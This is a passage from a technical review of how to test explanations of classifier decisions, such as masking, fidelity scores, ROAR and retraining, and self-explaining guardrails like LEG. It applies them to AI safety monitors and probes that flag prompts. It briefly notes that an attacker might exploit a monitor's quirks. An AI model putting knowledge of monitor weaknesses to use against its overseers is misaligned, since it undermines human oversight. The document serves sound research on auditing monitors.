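Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training as a remedy. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random, so the model learns from data how to handle missing words. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

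It also greatly changed the fidelity scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the most important words that a random search could find lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 56 points but the retrained model's by only 32. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to get when inputs are out-of-distribution, because a search can more easily find some set of words that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

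Learning to manage with few words can't explain the retrained model's results on the sentence-pair task. It should have made the model lose less confidence than the ordinary model when words were removed. But with only the best words that random search found, the ordinary model stayed fully confident, while the retrained model lost 15 points.

Developers could adapt this remedy to a probe by adding activations from masked prompts to its training data, without retraining the language model. This would take little compute, but masked prompts would still be unfamiliar to the language model itself. The loss of accuracy might also matter more for a monitor than for a film-review classifier. If a loss of 0.7 percentage points consisted entirely of false alarms on harmless traffic, the monitor would wrongly flag 7,000 more requests per million.

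Hase and colleagues do not promise that counterfactual training removes all influence of the random seed. The training uses random masks, unlike those in explanations. Training on real explanations instead could require up to a thousand times as many runs of the model.

### Many searches do worse than random guessing

A good replacement doesn't help much if the search fails to find a good mask. Hase and colleagues compared eight explanation methods, giving each the same budget, usually 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. The table shows results for five of these methods on BoolQ with the ordinary BERT model, in percentage points of confidence.

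| Method | How it works | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | improves ten random masks by swapping words | −1.2 | 72.8 |
| Random search | tries random masks and keeps the best | −0.6 | 55.8 |
| LIME | fits a simple model to perturbed inputs | 2.2 | 52.0 |
| Gradient search | optimizes a mask by gradient descent | 5.1 | 30.0 |
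| Integrated gradients | adds up gradients, without a mask | 20.8 | 16.8 |

Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues designed, was the only method that consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random masks, swaps kept words for removed ones, and accepts a swap only if the score improves. Its largest gains over the next best method were 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 points on comprehensiveness.

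The poor result for gradient search matters more here, because GNNExplainer and similar methods also optimize masks by gradient descent. Gradient search did worse than random search on both measures across all five datasets in the main comparison, with both ordinary and retrained models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient search on comprehensiveness, because Hase and colleagues tuned it for sufficiency and aimed for masks that keep about 5% of the words. Still, an overseer's team could easily run the same check on its own tool by comparing each optimized mask with the best of a few hundred random masks of the same size.

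Hase and colleagues also answer the complaint about hindsight bias, which is that searching for the smallest sufficient mask drops evidence the model used. They reply that a search finds only what its objective specifies. Critics who want every feature the model used should define "used" and then search for features that fit the definition.

### The reply that the removal did cause the change

A common form of the out-of-distribution objection is that nobody can tell whether a score fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reject this argument for a single trained model. They argue that if replacing some features changes the output, the replacement caused the change. Training on inputs with gaps would have produced a different model.

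This concession matters a lot to an overseer, who is examining one flag from one deployed monitor and doesn't care what another random seed would have produced. If the monitor gives low scores to prompts full of blanks because of an accident in its starting weights, that accident is still a fact about the deployed monitor, and an attacker might exploit it.

But the concession covers only statements of the form "replacing this part with that value changed the score by this much". People usually shorten this to "this part matters", which leaves out the replacement value. A small linear probe shows how much can depend on that value.

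Let the probe read two activations, h₁ and h₂, with

logit = −10 + h₁ + 2·h₂.

In ordinary traffic h₁ is about 10 and h₂ is about 0, so a typical request has a logit of 0 and a score of 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and a request arrives with h₁ = 11 and h₂ = 0.9. Its logit is −10 + 11 + 1.8 = 2.8, its score is 0.94, and the monitor flags it. To find out which activation was responsible, we replace each in turn, first with zero and then with its average.

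| Replaced activation | New value | New logit | Fall in logit | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 (zero) | −8.2 | 11 | 0.0003 |
| h₂ | 0 (zero) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| h₁ | 10 (average) | 1.8 | 1 | 0.86 |
| h₂ | 0 (average) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.73 |

When activations are replaced with zeros, h₁ ranks first by a wide margin (11 against 1.8). When they are replaced with averages, h₂ ranks first (1.8 against 1), and it is the only activation whose replacement clears the flag. Each row is accurate for this probe, and every replacement did cause the change listed beside it.

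Using zero as the baseline measures how much an activation contributes compared with its complete absence, which never happens to h₁ in practice. A typical harmless request would also get a contribution of 10 from h₁, so the zero baseline would rank h₁ first for nearly every request, flagged or not. Removal scores favour parts that are far from the baseline value, a bias that *GInX-Eval* (2023) mentions for graphs. Using the average instead measures what sets this request apart from normal traffic, which is usually what the overseer wants to know.

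The worry about random seeds applies even to models as simple as this probe. Suppose h₁ hardly varied from 10 in the training data. A second probe with logit 2·h₂ would then fit those data about equally well, because h₁ and the −10 in the first probe nearly cancel. Which probe the developers get depends on the starting weights and on any penalty for large weights. For the flagged request, the zero baseline gives h₁ an importance of 11 in the first probe and 0 in the second. With the average baseline, the values are 1 and 0, so they still differ, but by much less.

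A linear probe doesn't need a mask search to divide up its logit. Once we choose a baseline b, the difference between the two logits splits exactly into one share per activation:

logit(h) − logit(b) = w₁(h₁ − b₁) + w₂(h₂ − b₂) + …

In the example, the shares are 11 + 1.8 = 12.8 with zeros and 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 with averages. These sums are exact, and computing them doesn't require running the monitor on unfamiliar inputs. Masking is needed only to trace the score back through the language model to the words, and the out-of-distribution objection fully applies to that step.

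### Two ways to remove a message

In a graph-based monitor, even "removing an edge" can mean two things (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*). It can mean deleting the edge and letting the network recompute everything that depends on the number of edges, or leaving the edge in place and setting its message to zero.

Suppose a network averages the messages an agent receives, and three neighbours send messages worth 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.5. Deleting the first edge leaves two messages with an average of 0.3. Silencing it leaves three messages, one of them zero, with an average of 0.2. The results differ only because the network weights each surviving message at one half in the first case and one third in the second. A network that adds messages up would give 0.6 either way.

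Di Mauro and colleagues built two edge rankings for each model, one for each kind of removal, and tested both rankings under both kinds. The models were graph networks that classify molecules, online discussion threads and artificial graphs. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, how the two rankings compared depended on the kind of removal used in the test. In nine of them, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal used to build it, so a developer who builds and tests explanations with the same software may overrate them. In the nine control models, which sum messages, the two kinds of removal gave the same results to within rounding error.

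The choice also affected GNNExplainer. In 7 of the 11 combinations, the same ranking of edges received different scores under the two kinds of removal. Repeated runs of GNNExplainer on the same graph often produced rankings that had little in common, and Di Mauro and colleagues could not confirm that the rankings had settled even after 1,600 optimization steps.

They consider neither kind of removal correct in general. An overseer can sometimes choose between them based on the available remedy. G-Safeguard responds to an attack by deleting edges, so deletion is the better test of whether cutting a connection would have cleared the flag.

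### Using only real graphs

Several groups have tried to avoid strange inputs without retraining the model from scratch. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, take the strictest position, that explanations should use only graphs from the same distribution as the training data. They removed one edge at a time from the input to a network that detects cliques (groups of nodes that all connect to each other). The edge with the largest effect was not in a clique. Removing it split the graph in two, and the network had trained only on connected graphs.

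Their method runs the network on whole, real graphs. For each graph it explains, it finds the ten most similar graphs with the same label and the ten most similar with a different label. It then adjusts the weight of each node to make the graph look more like the second group and less like the first. The explanation consists of the nodes that have to lose weight. On artificial graphs containing either a clique or a cycle, the method ranked 99% of clique edges and 78% of cycle edges at the top. The figures were 73% and 43% for GNNExplainer, and 58% and 41% for random guessing.

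The method measures similarity with the network's own internal vectors, so it assumes that distances between these vectors reflect what matters for the decision. It also needs comparable examples, which a monitor may not have for a new kind of attack. More seriously, real data can't separate features that always occur together. If every request with "breach" also contains "exploited", only an artificial input with one word and not the other can show which word the monitor responds to.

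### Removing a little at a time

Robust fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, still uses artificial inputs but makes them less strange. To measure necessity, it removes each highlighted edge with a probability of 10%, instead of removing all of them. To measure sufficiency, it keeps all the highlighted edges and removes each of the others with a probability of 10%. Zheng and colleagues repeated this 50 times and averaged the results.

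Zheng and colleagues tested whether the scores could rank explanations by their distance from a pattern known to determine the label. A perfect necessity score would have a correlation of −1 with that distance. For one network on a set of molecules, the ordinary score had a correlation of −0.19 and the robust score −1.00. The robust score's correlation was −0.99 or better for seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset. For the eighth it was +1.00, which means the score ranked the explanations exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this network had generalised poorly.

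That failure fits the assumptions behind their proof, which are that the label depends on whether a certain pattern is present and that the classifier's reliability declines only slowly as edges disappear. Someone using the score on a real monitor would not know whether the second assumption holds.

Removing a little at a time also makes backup reasons hard to detect. The earlier monitor scores 0.88 if either "breach" or "exploited" is present and 0.12 if neither is. An explanation that highlights both words is complete, and removing both lowers the score by 0.76. Robust fidelity removes both only 1% of the time, so the average fall is 0.008. The average fall would be 0.145 for a monitor that scores 0.88 only when both words are present. A low robust score can therefore mean that the highlighted words don't matter or that each has a substitute.

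### Adapting a copy of the model

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) criticise robust fidelity because a classifier can be unreliable even after a small removal, and because 10% of a large explanation may still be a lot to remove. They therefore fine-tune a copy of the classifier on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input, and never remove more than that share when they test an explanation. Because the training masks are random, one copy can be used to compare many explanation methods, whereas ROAR, the best-known retraining test, needs a new model for each.

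They tested the scores on explanations to which they had added known amounts of noise. A perfect necessity score would again have a correlation of −1 with the amount of noise. For one explanation method on small photographs, the correlation was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. But on sentences from film reviews, all three scores ranked the explanations almost perfectly. The out-of-distribution problem may therefore be milder for some text classifiers than for image classifiers, though the film-review test used a small recurrent network, not a large language model.

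F-Fidelity assumes that the fine-tuned copy relies on the same features as the original monitor. Fine-tuning trains the copy to handle masked inputs, and it may do so by using features that the original ignored. An explanation could then score well when tested on the copy but badly on the monitor that raised the flag.

Graph networks have an additional problem with the fractional weights that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer use during their search. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, trained a network on artificial graphs whose edges were either present or absent. It classified one graph correctly, but misclassified it when they gave the important edges a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.3, as a mask does halfway through the search. The network was accurate only when all weights were close to 1. They also found that robustness varied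 substantially with the random seed, which supports the argument of Hase and colleagues. Sensitivity varies between architectures too. *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (2026) reports that keeping only the highlighted part of a graph barely affected an attention-based network on one dataset, but clearly hurt a simpler network on another.

Chen and colleagues repair this with STORE, which first runs an ordinary explanation method to select a generous set of edges. It then gives those edges high random weights and the rest low ones, trains a copy of the network on these weighted graphs together with the originals, and explains the copy. Up to three rounds are usually enough. With PGExplainer on a set of molecules, agreement with the known patterns rose from 0.53 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With GNNExplainer, the changes were small, and the result got slightly worse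 on one of five datasets.

Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation of the copy also holds for the original under two conditions. The copy and the original must both be nearly as accurate as possible, and each input must have exactly one correct explanation, which stays the same when the graph grows. The second condition is doubtful because Funke and colleagues found several separate explanations for about half the predictions they studied.

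STORE also trains the copy to rely on the edges that the first explanation selected, even though that explanation came from a search Chen and colleagues consider unreliable. In their experiments on molecules, the original network stayed accurate when the supposedly important bonds had low weights and the background had high ones, so it may have been predicting from the background. After the extra training, the copy concentrated on the expected bonds. If a monitor had the same defect, an engineer looking for it would not see it in the explanation of the copy.

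## The view that importance must be tested by removing features and retraining

One response to the out-of-distribution objection is to train a new model on inputs with parts deleted. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) propose a test of this kind, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Because the new model is trained on such inputs, the deletions alone shouldn't make it perform badly. If it still does, the deleted parts probably held information it needed.

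Researchers have tried the test mostly on small models because each measurement requires a full retraining. The test is still well regarded, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, calls it "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria".

### How ROAR works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on the original data, then run the explanation method on every input in the training set and the test set.
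2. In each input, replace the parts that the method ranks highest (the top 30%, say) with an uninformative value. For images, Hooker and colleagues use the average colour.
3. Train a new model of the same design from random starting weights on the altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat this for several shares between 10% and 90%, training five models at each share to average out luck.
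5. Do the same with parts chosen at random.

The better an explanation method is at identifying important features, the faster accuracy should fall when those features are removed and the model is retrained. Choosing features at random doesn't depend on the model, so a method that doesn't lower accuracy faster than random removal is no better than guessing.

Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features. Each example has the form

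x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise.

Here z, η and ε are random, while a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. The last twelve entries of a are zero, so only the first four features depend on z. The other twelve contain only noise, but η, the largest part of that noise, also adds noise to the four informative features.

Hooker and colleagues then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve noise features. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve were gone. They conclude that only the retraining test exposed the bad ranking.

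The formula also allows a reading less favourable to ROAR. A linear model trained on these data gives some weight to the noise features, because they let it estimate η and subtract it from the informative ones. Removing the noise features from this model brings the noise back and lowers its accuracy, so the model did rely on them. The retrained model can do without them because it can cancel η by combining the four informative features. ROAR therefore correctly found which features predict the label, but the original model also used others.

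### Most image explanations did worse than random

The main experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on three large sets of photographs. On one of these, ImageNet, it classified 76.68% of clean images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new model trained on images with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike the original training images, rather than because information was lost. This strongly supports the out-of-distribution objection.

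They then tested explanation methods, with these results on all three sets:

| Method | How it ranks pixels | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | by how strongly a small change in the pixel affects the output | worse |
| Integrated gradients | by adding up gradients between a black image and the real one | worse |
| Guided backpropagation | by gradients, after blocking negative signals | worse |
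| SmoothGrad | by averaging explanations of 15 noisy copies of the image | worse |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | by squaring those 15 explanations before averaging | much better |
| VarGrad | by the variance of those 15 explanations | much better |

A simple edge detector, which ignores the classifier, did at least as well as the first three methods. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why the last two did so well. Squaring a single explanation made it only slightly better than random. The researchers noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

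None of these methods optimizes a mask, so the table isn't direct evidence against GNNExplainer or DiffMask. The closest test of mask optimization under retraining comes from work on graph networks.

### The same test on graphs

*GInX-Eval* adapts ROAR to graph networks, the kind of model inside a monitor like G-Safeguard. It removes the edges that an explanation method ranks highest, fine-tunes the existing network on the reduced graphs instead of starting from random weights, and measures accuracy on reduced test graphs. The GInX score after removing a share t of the edges is

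GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy,

so a high score means that the missing edges were informative. A second score, EdgeRank, measures whether a method puts the most informative edges first:

EdgeRank = sum over t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8 of (1 − t) · (GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)).

A 0.4 rise in the GInX score adds 0.4 to EdgeRank if it occurs over the first 10% of edges removed, but only 0.08 if it occurs between 80% and 90%.

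The experiments covered two sets of artificial graphs, three sets of molecules, and handwritten zeros and ones converted into graphs. The pattern that determines the label is known for all of these except one set of molecules, so explanation methods could be compared with three reference rankings. "Truth" puts the edges of the known pattern first, "Inverse" puts them last, and "Random" shuffles the edges.

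Ordinary fidelity scores did badly in this comparison. Inverse, the worst possible explanation, got by far the best score on the handwritten digits, and Random came first on one set of artificial graphs. Truth scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on every set except Benzene, where the task is to detect a benzene ring in a molecule.

Fine-tuning corrected the order of the three rankings on a set of artificial graphs that contain either house-shaped or grid-shaped patterns. With the Truth ranking, accuracy fell sharply once 10% of the edges were removed. With Random, it began to fall after 20%, and with Inverse, it did not fall. Without fine-tuning, removing edges by any of the three rankings had lowered accuracy.

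GNNExplainer did better than the gradient-based methods on most datasets, whereas they did better under ordinary fidelity. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion (removing one part at a time), RCExplainer and PGExplainer were no better than Random. The result for PGExplainer is uncertain, though, because *GInX-Eval* also lists it among the methods that find informative edges but rank them poorly.

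A larger problem is that Random did about as well as Truth on every dataset with a known pattern except Benzene. If a perfect explanation barely beats a random one, "no better than random" is weak evidence against PGExplainer or any other method. *GInX-Eval* suggests that a random selection includes a few edges of the true pattern, and that removing those few may be enough to break the pattern. Random edges may also be correlated with informative ones.

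The size of the patterns probably adds to the problem. In one set of molecules, the true pattern makes up about 4% of the edges, so even the smallest step, which removes 10% of edges, removes the whole pattern and other edges too. On the handwritten digits, accuracy changed by only about one percentage point however many edges were missing, so the test cannot distinguish good edge rankings from bad ones. The network could presumably recognise a digit from the nodes alone.

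Developers of a graph-based monitor could check for this before relying on the test. They could simulate conversations in which they know which messages carry the planted instruction, and see whether removing those messages hurts a fine-tuned monitor's performance more than removing random ones. If it doesn't, they can't use the test to rank explanation methods for that monitor.

### The new model can use other evidence

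Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is not the one they explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed parts were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either those parts were uninformative or the rest of the input contained the same information.

That last possibility matters for monitors because duplicate evidence is common. Suppose the probe in the earlier example, which responds to company names, could have relied equally well on the words about break-ins in its training prompts. A faithful explanation highlights the names. When developers delete the names and retrain, the new probe learns the words about break-ins instead and is just as accurate. The faithful explanation then scores poorly, even though the original probe never used those words.

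Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) show the same problem in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* with the film review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explanation highlights "great" and the test removes it, a model retrained without it can still tell from "liked" that the review is positive. They propose Recursive ROAR, which removes a tenth of the words, retrains the model, uses an explanation of the new model to choose the next tenth, and so on. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should highlight "liked", which is then removed in the next round.

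They tried both versions on the 16-feature problem, using a linear model's weights as the explanation. This is the nearest published case to a linear probe. Plain ROAR rated the weights as worse than the correct ranking, while Recursive ROAR gave both the same result. On medical records averaging more than 2,000 words, only Recursive ROAR showed that gradients were better than random at finding the words that predict diabetes.

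Across eight text datasets and two kinds of language model, Madsen and colleagues found no explanation method that was consistently best. A method could do better than random on one task or model but not on another. A good result on film reviews is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on a monitor for cyberattacks.

But recursion strengthens the other objection. Each round after the first tests explanations of a newly retrained model, so a high final score shows that the method works well on a series of related models, but not that the highlights on the original flag were right.

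Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) add in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that ROAR measures which features matter to a model's accuracy, not to any particular prediction. They used it to compare two well-regarded explanation methods on house prices and particle collisions. Removing the features ranked most important hurt the retrained models about as much as removing the others. Either both methods had failed or the features could replace one another. The second explanation is plausible for the collisions, because 8 of the 16 features could be calculated from the other 8.

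An overseer would have trouble using even a perfect ROAR result. A method could get an excellent score over 100,000 prompts and still be wrong about the Equifax request, and the overseer couldn't tell from the score. The score is more useful to a team choosing which explanation tool to install.

Developers can test the same model they deploy if they train the monitor on masked inputs before deployment, much as Hase and colleagues do in counterfactual training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that a similar method caused no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets.

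### Removing features can leave clues

ROAR assumes that deleting the important parts deletes their information. The shape of the gaps can give some of it back.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so the test blanks it out. A model retrained on the altered images can get every answer right by checking which side the blank is on. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good explanation gets a very low score.

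They express the problem as an identity. Let C be the correct class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate the new model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third offsets the second only if the mask is hard to work out from the altered image. When every gap has the same conspicuous colour, anyone can see exactly where the mask is, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

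Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on only the masks for images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy without any pixel values, compared with 85% for full images. A mask token in a prompt marks missing text as plainly as a block of colour marks missing pixels, so a retrained text monitor could probably learn from similar clues.

Their remedy, called ROAD (remove and debias), makes the gaps harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one), plus a little noise. With these replacements, explanation methods ranked in nearly the same order with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, compared with 0.15 when all gaps were filled with one fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore skip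 retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. ROAD doesn't transfer directly to prompts, because words have no neighbours that can be averaged. For text, F-Fidelity avoids the leak during fine-tuning by masking at random, since random gaps carry no information about the label.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace many of the "worse than random" results to another clue that ROAR leaves in the data, the strongest evidence against the model's decision. Many explanation methods give positive scores to evidence for the decision and negative scores to evidence against it, and ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first.

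Most prompts that a monitor checks contain some words that suggest an attack and some that suggest harmless intent. The test deletes the attack words from prompts the monitor classifies as attacks, and the harmless words from prompts it classifies as harmless. The attack prompts now look harmless, and the harmless prompts look like attacks. A new monitor could learn this reversed rule and be highly accurate, which would make explanations that were right about every word look useless.

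Cai and colleagues showed the effect with integrated gradients on three image datasets. They either removed the 90% of pixels with the highest scores, as ROAR does, or kept only the 10% with the highest scores. The table shows the retrained models' accuracy in percent.

| Images | Random 10% kept | Highest-scoring 90% removed (lower is better) | Highest-scoring 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
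| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 78.6 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 63.3 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 60.2 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

On the digits, integrated gradients appears to perform very badly when the test removes pixels and almost perfectly when it keeps them. The lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels was enough for 97% accuracy because it included pixels that counted strongly against the classifier's answer. Cai and colleagues recommend the version that keeps pixels, though Hooker and colleagues had earlier found that it barely distinguished between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed methods that give negative scores with methods that remove the negative signs by squaring the scores.

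Squaring may also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Neither method produces negative scores, so removing the top-scoring features removes strong evidence in either direction. But Hooker and colleagues found that squaring alone improved results only slightly, so something else must have contributed.

### A better score for a map that ignores the model

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that an explanation can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. Their counterexample uses only two features, which we can think of as words in a request.

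Suppose "breach" and "exploited" each appear in half of all requests, independently, and a request is an attack exactly when it contains "breach". Monitor A relies on "breach" and is always right. Monitor B relies on "exploited", which is unrelated to attacks, so it is right only half the time. An honest explanation highlights the word each monitor relies on, while a fixed explanation always highlights "breach" without examining the monitor.

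ROAR removes the highlighted word from every request and trains a new monitor on the other one:

| Explanation | New accuracy for monitor A | New accuracy for monitor B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Fixed | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Lower accuracy counts as better, so the fixed explanation scores better than the honest one, because of monitor B. The honest explanation of B highlights "exploited", and after that word is removed, the new monitor can still use "breach", the word that actually predicts attacks. Yet the honest explanation of B is the one an overseer most needs, because it shows that B is broken.

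Keeping the highlighted word instead of removing it doesn't help. The new monitors would then average 75% with the honest explanation and 100% with the fixed one. Higher is better in that version, so the fixed explanation would again be rated above the honest one.

Song and colleagues construct the fixed explanation by applying a simple calculation to the honest one. The honest map gives the words scores of (2, 1) for monitor A and (1, 2) for monitor B, which add up to 3 in either case. The new map gives "breach" a score of 3 and "exploited" slightly less than 3, so it is identical for both monitors. A theorem called the data processing inequality guarantees that no such calculation can add information about the model. This calculation removes all the information the honest map held about the model, but the new map still scores better on the retraining test.

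They then looked for the same effect in real images. They smoothed nine kinds of map, including some simple baselines, without using the image or the classifier. One method blurred the map, and the other replaced each value with the largest value nearby (max-pooling). Three datasets and three removal levels gave 81 comparisons for each method. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 and max-pooling in 74. Under ROAD, the numbers were 78 and 76, so better replacement values did not solve the problem. Some of the improvements were small.

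The likely cause is the shape of the removed area. When Song and colleagues removed half the pixels at random from photographs of birds, a retrained classifier was still right 71% of the time. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, accuracy fell to 28%. Both masks were chosen without using the classifier, but a solid block hides a whole part of the bird, while scattered gaps leave enough of it visible to identify. Across explanation methods, the smoothness of the masks alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy.

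This casts doubt on earlier rankings. The methods that did best in tests by Hooker and colleagues removed whole objects, so some of their advantage may have come from the shape of the removed areas. The same doubt applies to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which cites a sharper fall in accuracy under ROAR as evidence that its new method finds the pixels behind the model's decisions. Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of smoothness alongside each ROAR score so that readers can check for this effect.

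All their experiments used images, and they leave open whether the findings carry over to text and graphs. In a prompt, a run of neighbouring words would correspond to a solid block in an image. Developers of a text monitor could remove either random scattered words or a random passage of the same total length, retrain the monitor in each case, and compare how much its performance drops. If removing the passage does much more damage, a method that highlights whole phrases will have an unfair advantage. The two-word counterexample does not depend on images and applies to any monitor whose training data contain evidence that the monitor ignores.

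### Retraining a probe

Probes take the least compute to retrain. The language model stays fixed, so a developer who has saved its activations only has to fit a new list of weights. Explaining the training data can take far more compute. A mask search with 1,000 runs per prompt, applied to 10,000 training prompts, requires 10 million runs of the language model before any retraining starts. If the test removes words, the model must also process every shortened prompt to produce new activations.

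Cai and colleagues tried something similar on image classifiers by freezing the hidden layers and retraining only the final layer, which was about 100 times faster than full retraining. They argue that this also keeps the test closer to the original model, because the frozen layers can't learn to use new evidence. That argument is weaker for a probe, because the retrained layer is the entire probe rather than a small part of it, so retraining replaces the monitor that raised the flag.

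A small example shows what can go wrong. Let s be a signal that is positive for attacks and negative for harmless requests. Let n measure something irrelevant, such as how technical the text is, with an average of zero. The probe reads three activations:

h₁ = s + n, h₂ = s + 2n, h₃ = n.

Many sets of weights recover s exactly. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training, favours the logit h₁ − h₃. The probe flags a request when this is above zero. For two highly technical requests with n = 3, we get:

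| Request | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Deployed probe | Deployed probe with h₃ set to 0 | New probe trained without h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (s = 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless (s = −1) | 2 | 5 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The deployed probe depends on h₃. Setting h₃ to zero, its average value, causes a false alarm on the harmless request. But a new probe trained without h₃ can use 2h₁ − h₂, which also equals s, with perfect accuracy. ROAR would therefore rate h₃ as unimportant. The same is true of h₁, because h₂ − 2h₃ equals s. Retraining shows that the activations contain the signal in several forms, but it doesn't show which form the deployed probe uses.

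The deployed weights of a linear probe are enough to answer that question. Hama and colleagues prove that for logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe, ranking features by their Shapley values gives the best possible order for a deletion test on the existing model. For the logit of a linear probe, these values are the exact shares calculated earlier from the weights and a baseline.

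Retraining is the right experiment when someone plans to change the monitor. If an engineer finds that a probe relies on company names, the obvious repair is to remove the names from the training prompts and fit a new probe. Testing the new probe on new prompts shows how much accuracy the repair lost, and running it on the Equifax request shows whether the false alarm is gone.

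## The view that monitors should explain themselves by design

Masks, fidelity scores and retraining tests all examine a finished monitor from outside, and each has to alter either the monitor or its input. A self-explaining monitor outputs its reasons together with its score, so the overseer doesn't have to search for them. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) argue in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* that guardrails, which are monitors that screen prompts before a language model answers them, should be built this way. Reviewers and auditors may need to check that a blocked prompt broke a company's policy or the law, and an after-the-fact method such as LIME may misreport why the guardrail blocked it.

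Built-in explanations are also fast. The mid-sized version of their guardrail classifies a prompt and labels its words in about 8 milliseconds. In their comparison, LIME runs a similar classifier 1,500 times per prompt, which would take about 12 seconds at that speed if the runs were sequential.

Training a monitor to explain its decisions may even make it more accurate. Islam and Surdeanu tested their guardrails on XSTest, which contains prompts that, like the Equifax request, are harmless but use alarming words. One example is a question about how to kill a Python process. Their largest guardrail wrongly flagged as few as 1.6% of these prompts, compared with 6.4% for the same network trained without word labels. Across six such comparisons, the word labels reduced false alarms in four and slightly increased them in one.

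### A guardrail that labels unsafe words

The Lightweight Explainable Guardrail (LEG) passes the prompt through a small language model, the encoder, which computes a vector for each word. One linear classifier uses a weighted average of these vectors to label the whole prompt as safe or unsafe, and a second uses the vectors to label each word the same way. Training adjusts the shared encoder for both tasks.

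Existing collections of prompts don't mark the unsafe words, so Islam and Surdeanu had GPT-4o-mini do it. They asked it twice about each prompt, once why it was safe and once why it was unsafe. They kept the answers only if GPT-4o-mini gave the correct verdict both times, even though one of the questions assumed the wrong one, and used only the words it listed in both answers. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, this left "hack" and "steal personal data". The method produced labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts in each of three datasets.

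GPT-4o-mini chose these labels without access to LEG, so the word classifier learns to predict which words another model considers dangerous, not which words led LEG to its decision. Its output doesn't affect the decision about the prompt either. This matters most for false alarms. Islam and Surdeanu treat "kill" as unsafe in "How to kill someone?" but as harmless in "How to kill a computer process?" A perfect word classifier would therefore highlight nothing in the Equifax request. If the prompt classifier flagged the request anyway, the overseer would get no explanation for the flag.

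On the standard AEGIS2.0 prompt set, the largest LEG agreed with GPT-4o-mini's word labels with an F1 score of 79.6, compared with 45.9 for SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) and 31.7 for LIME. This is weak evidence against the post-hoc methods, because LEG had trained on labels from the same source. SHAP was also explaining a different classifier, which may have relied on different words from the ones GPT-4o-mini labeled.

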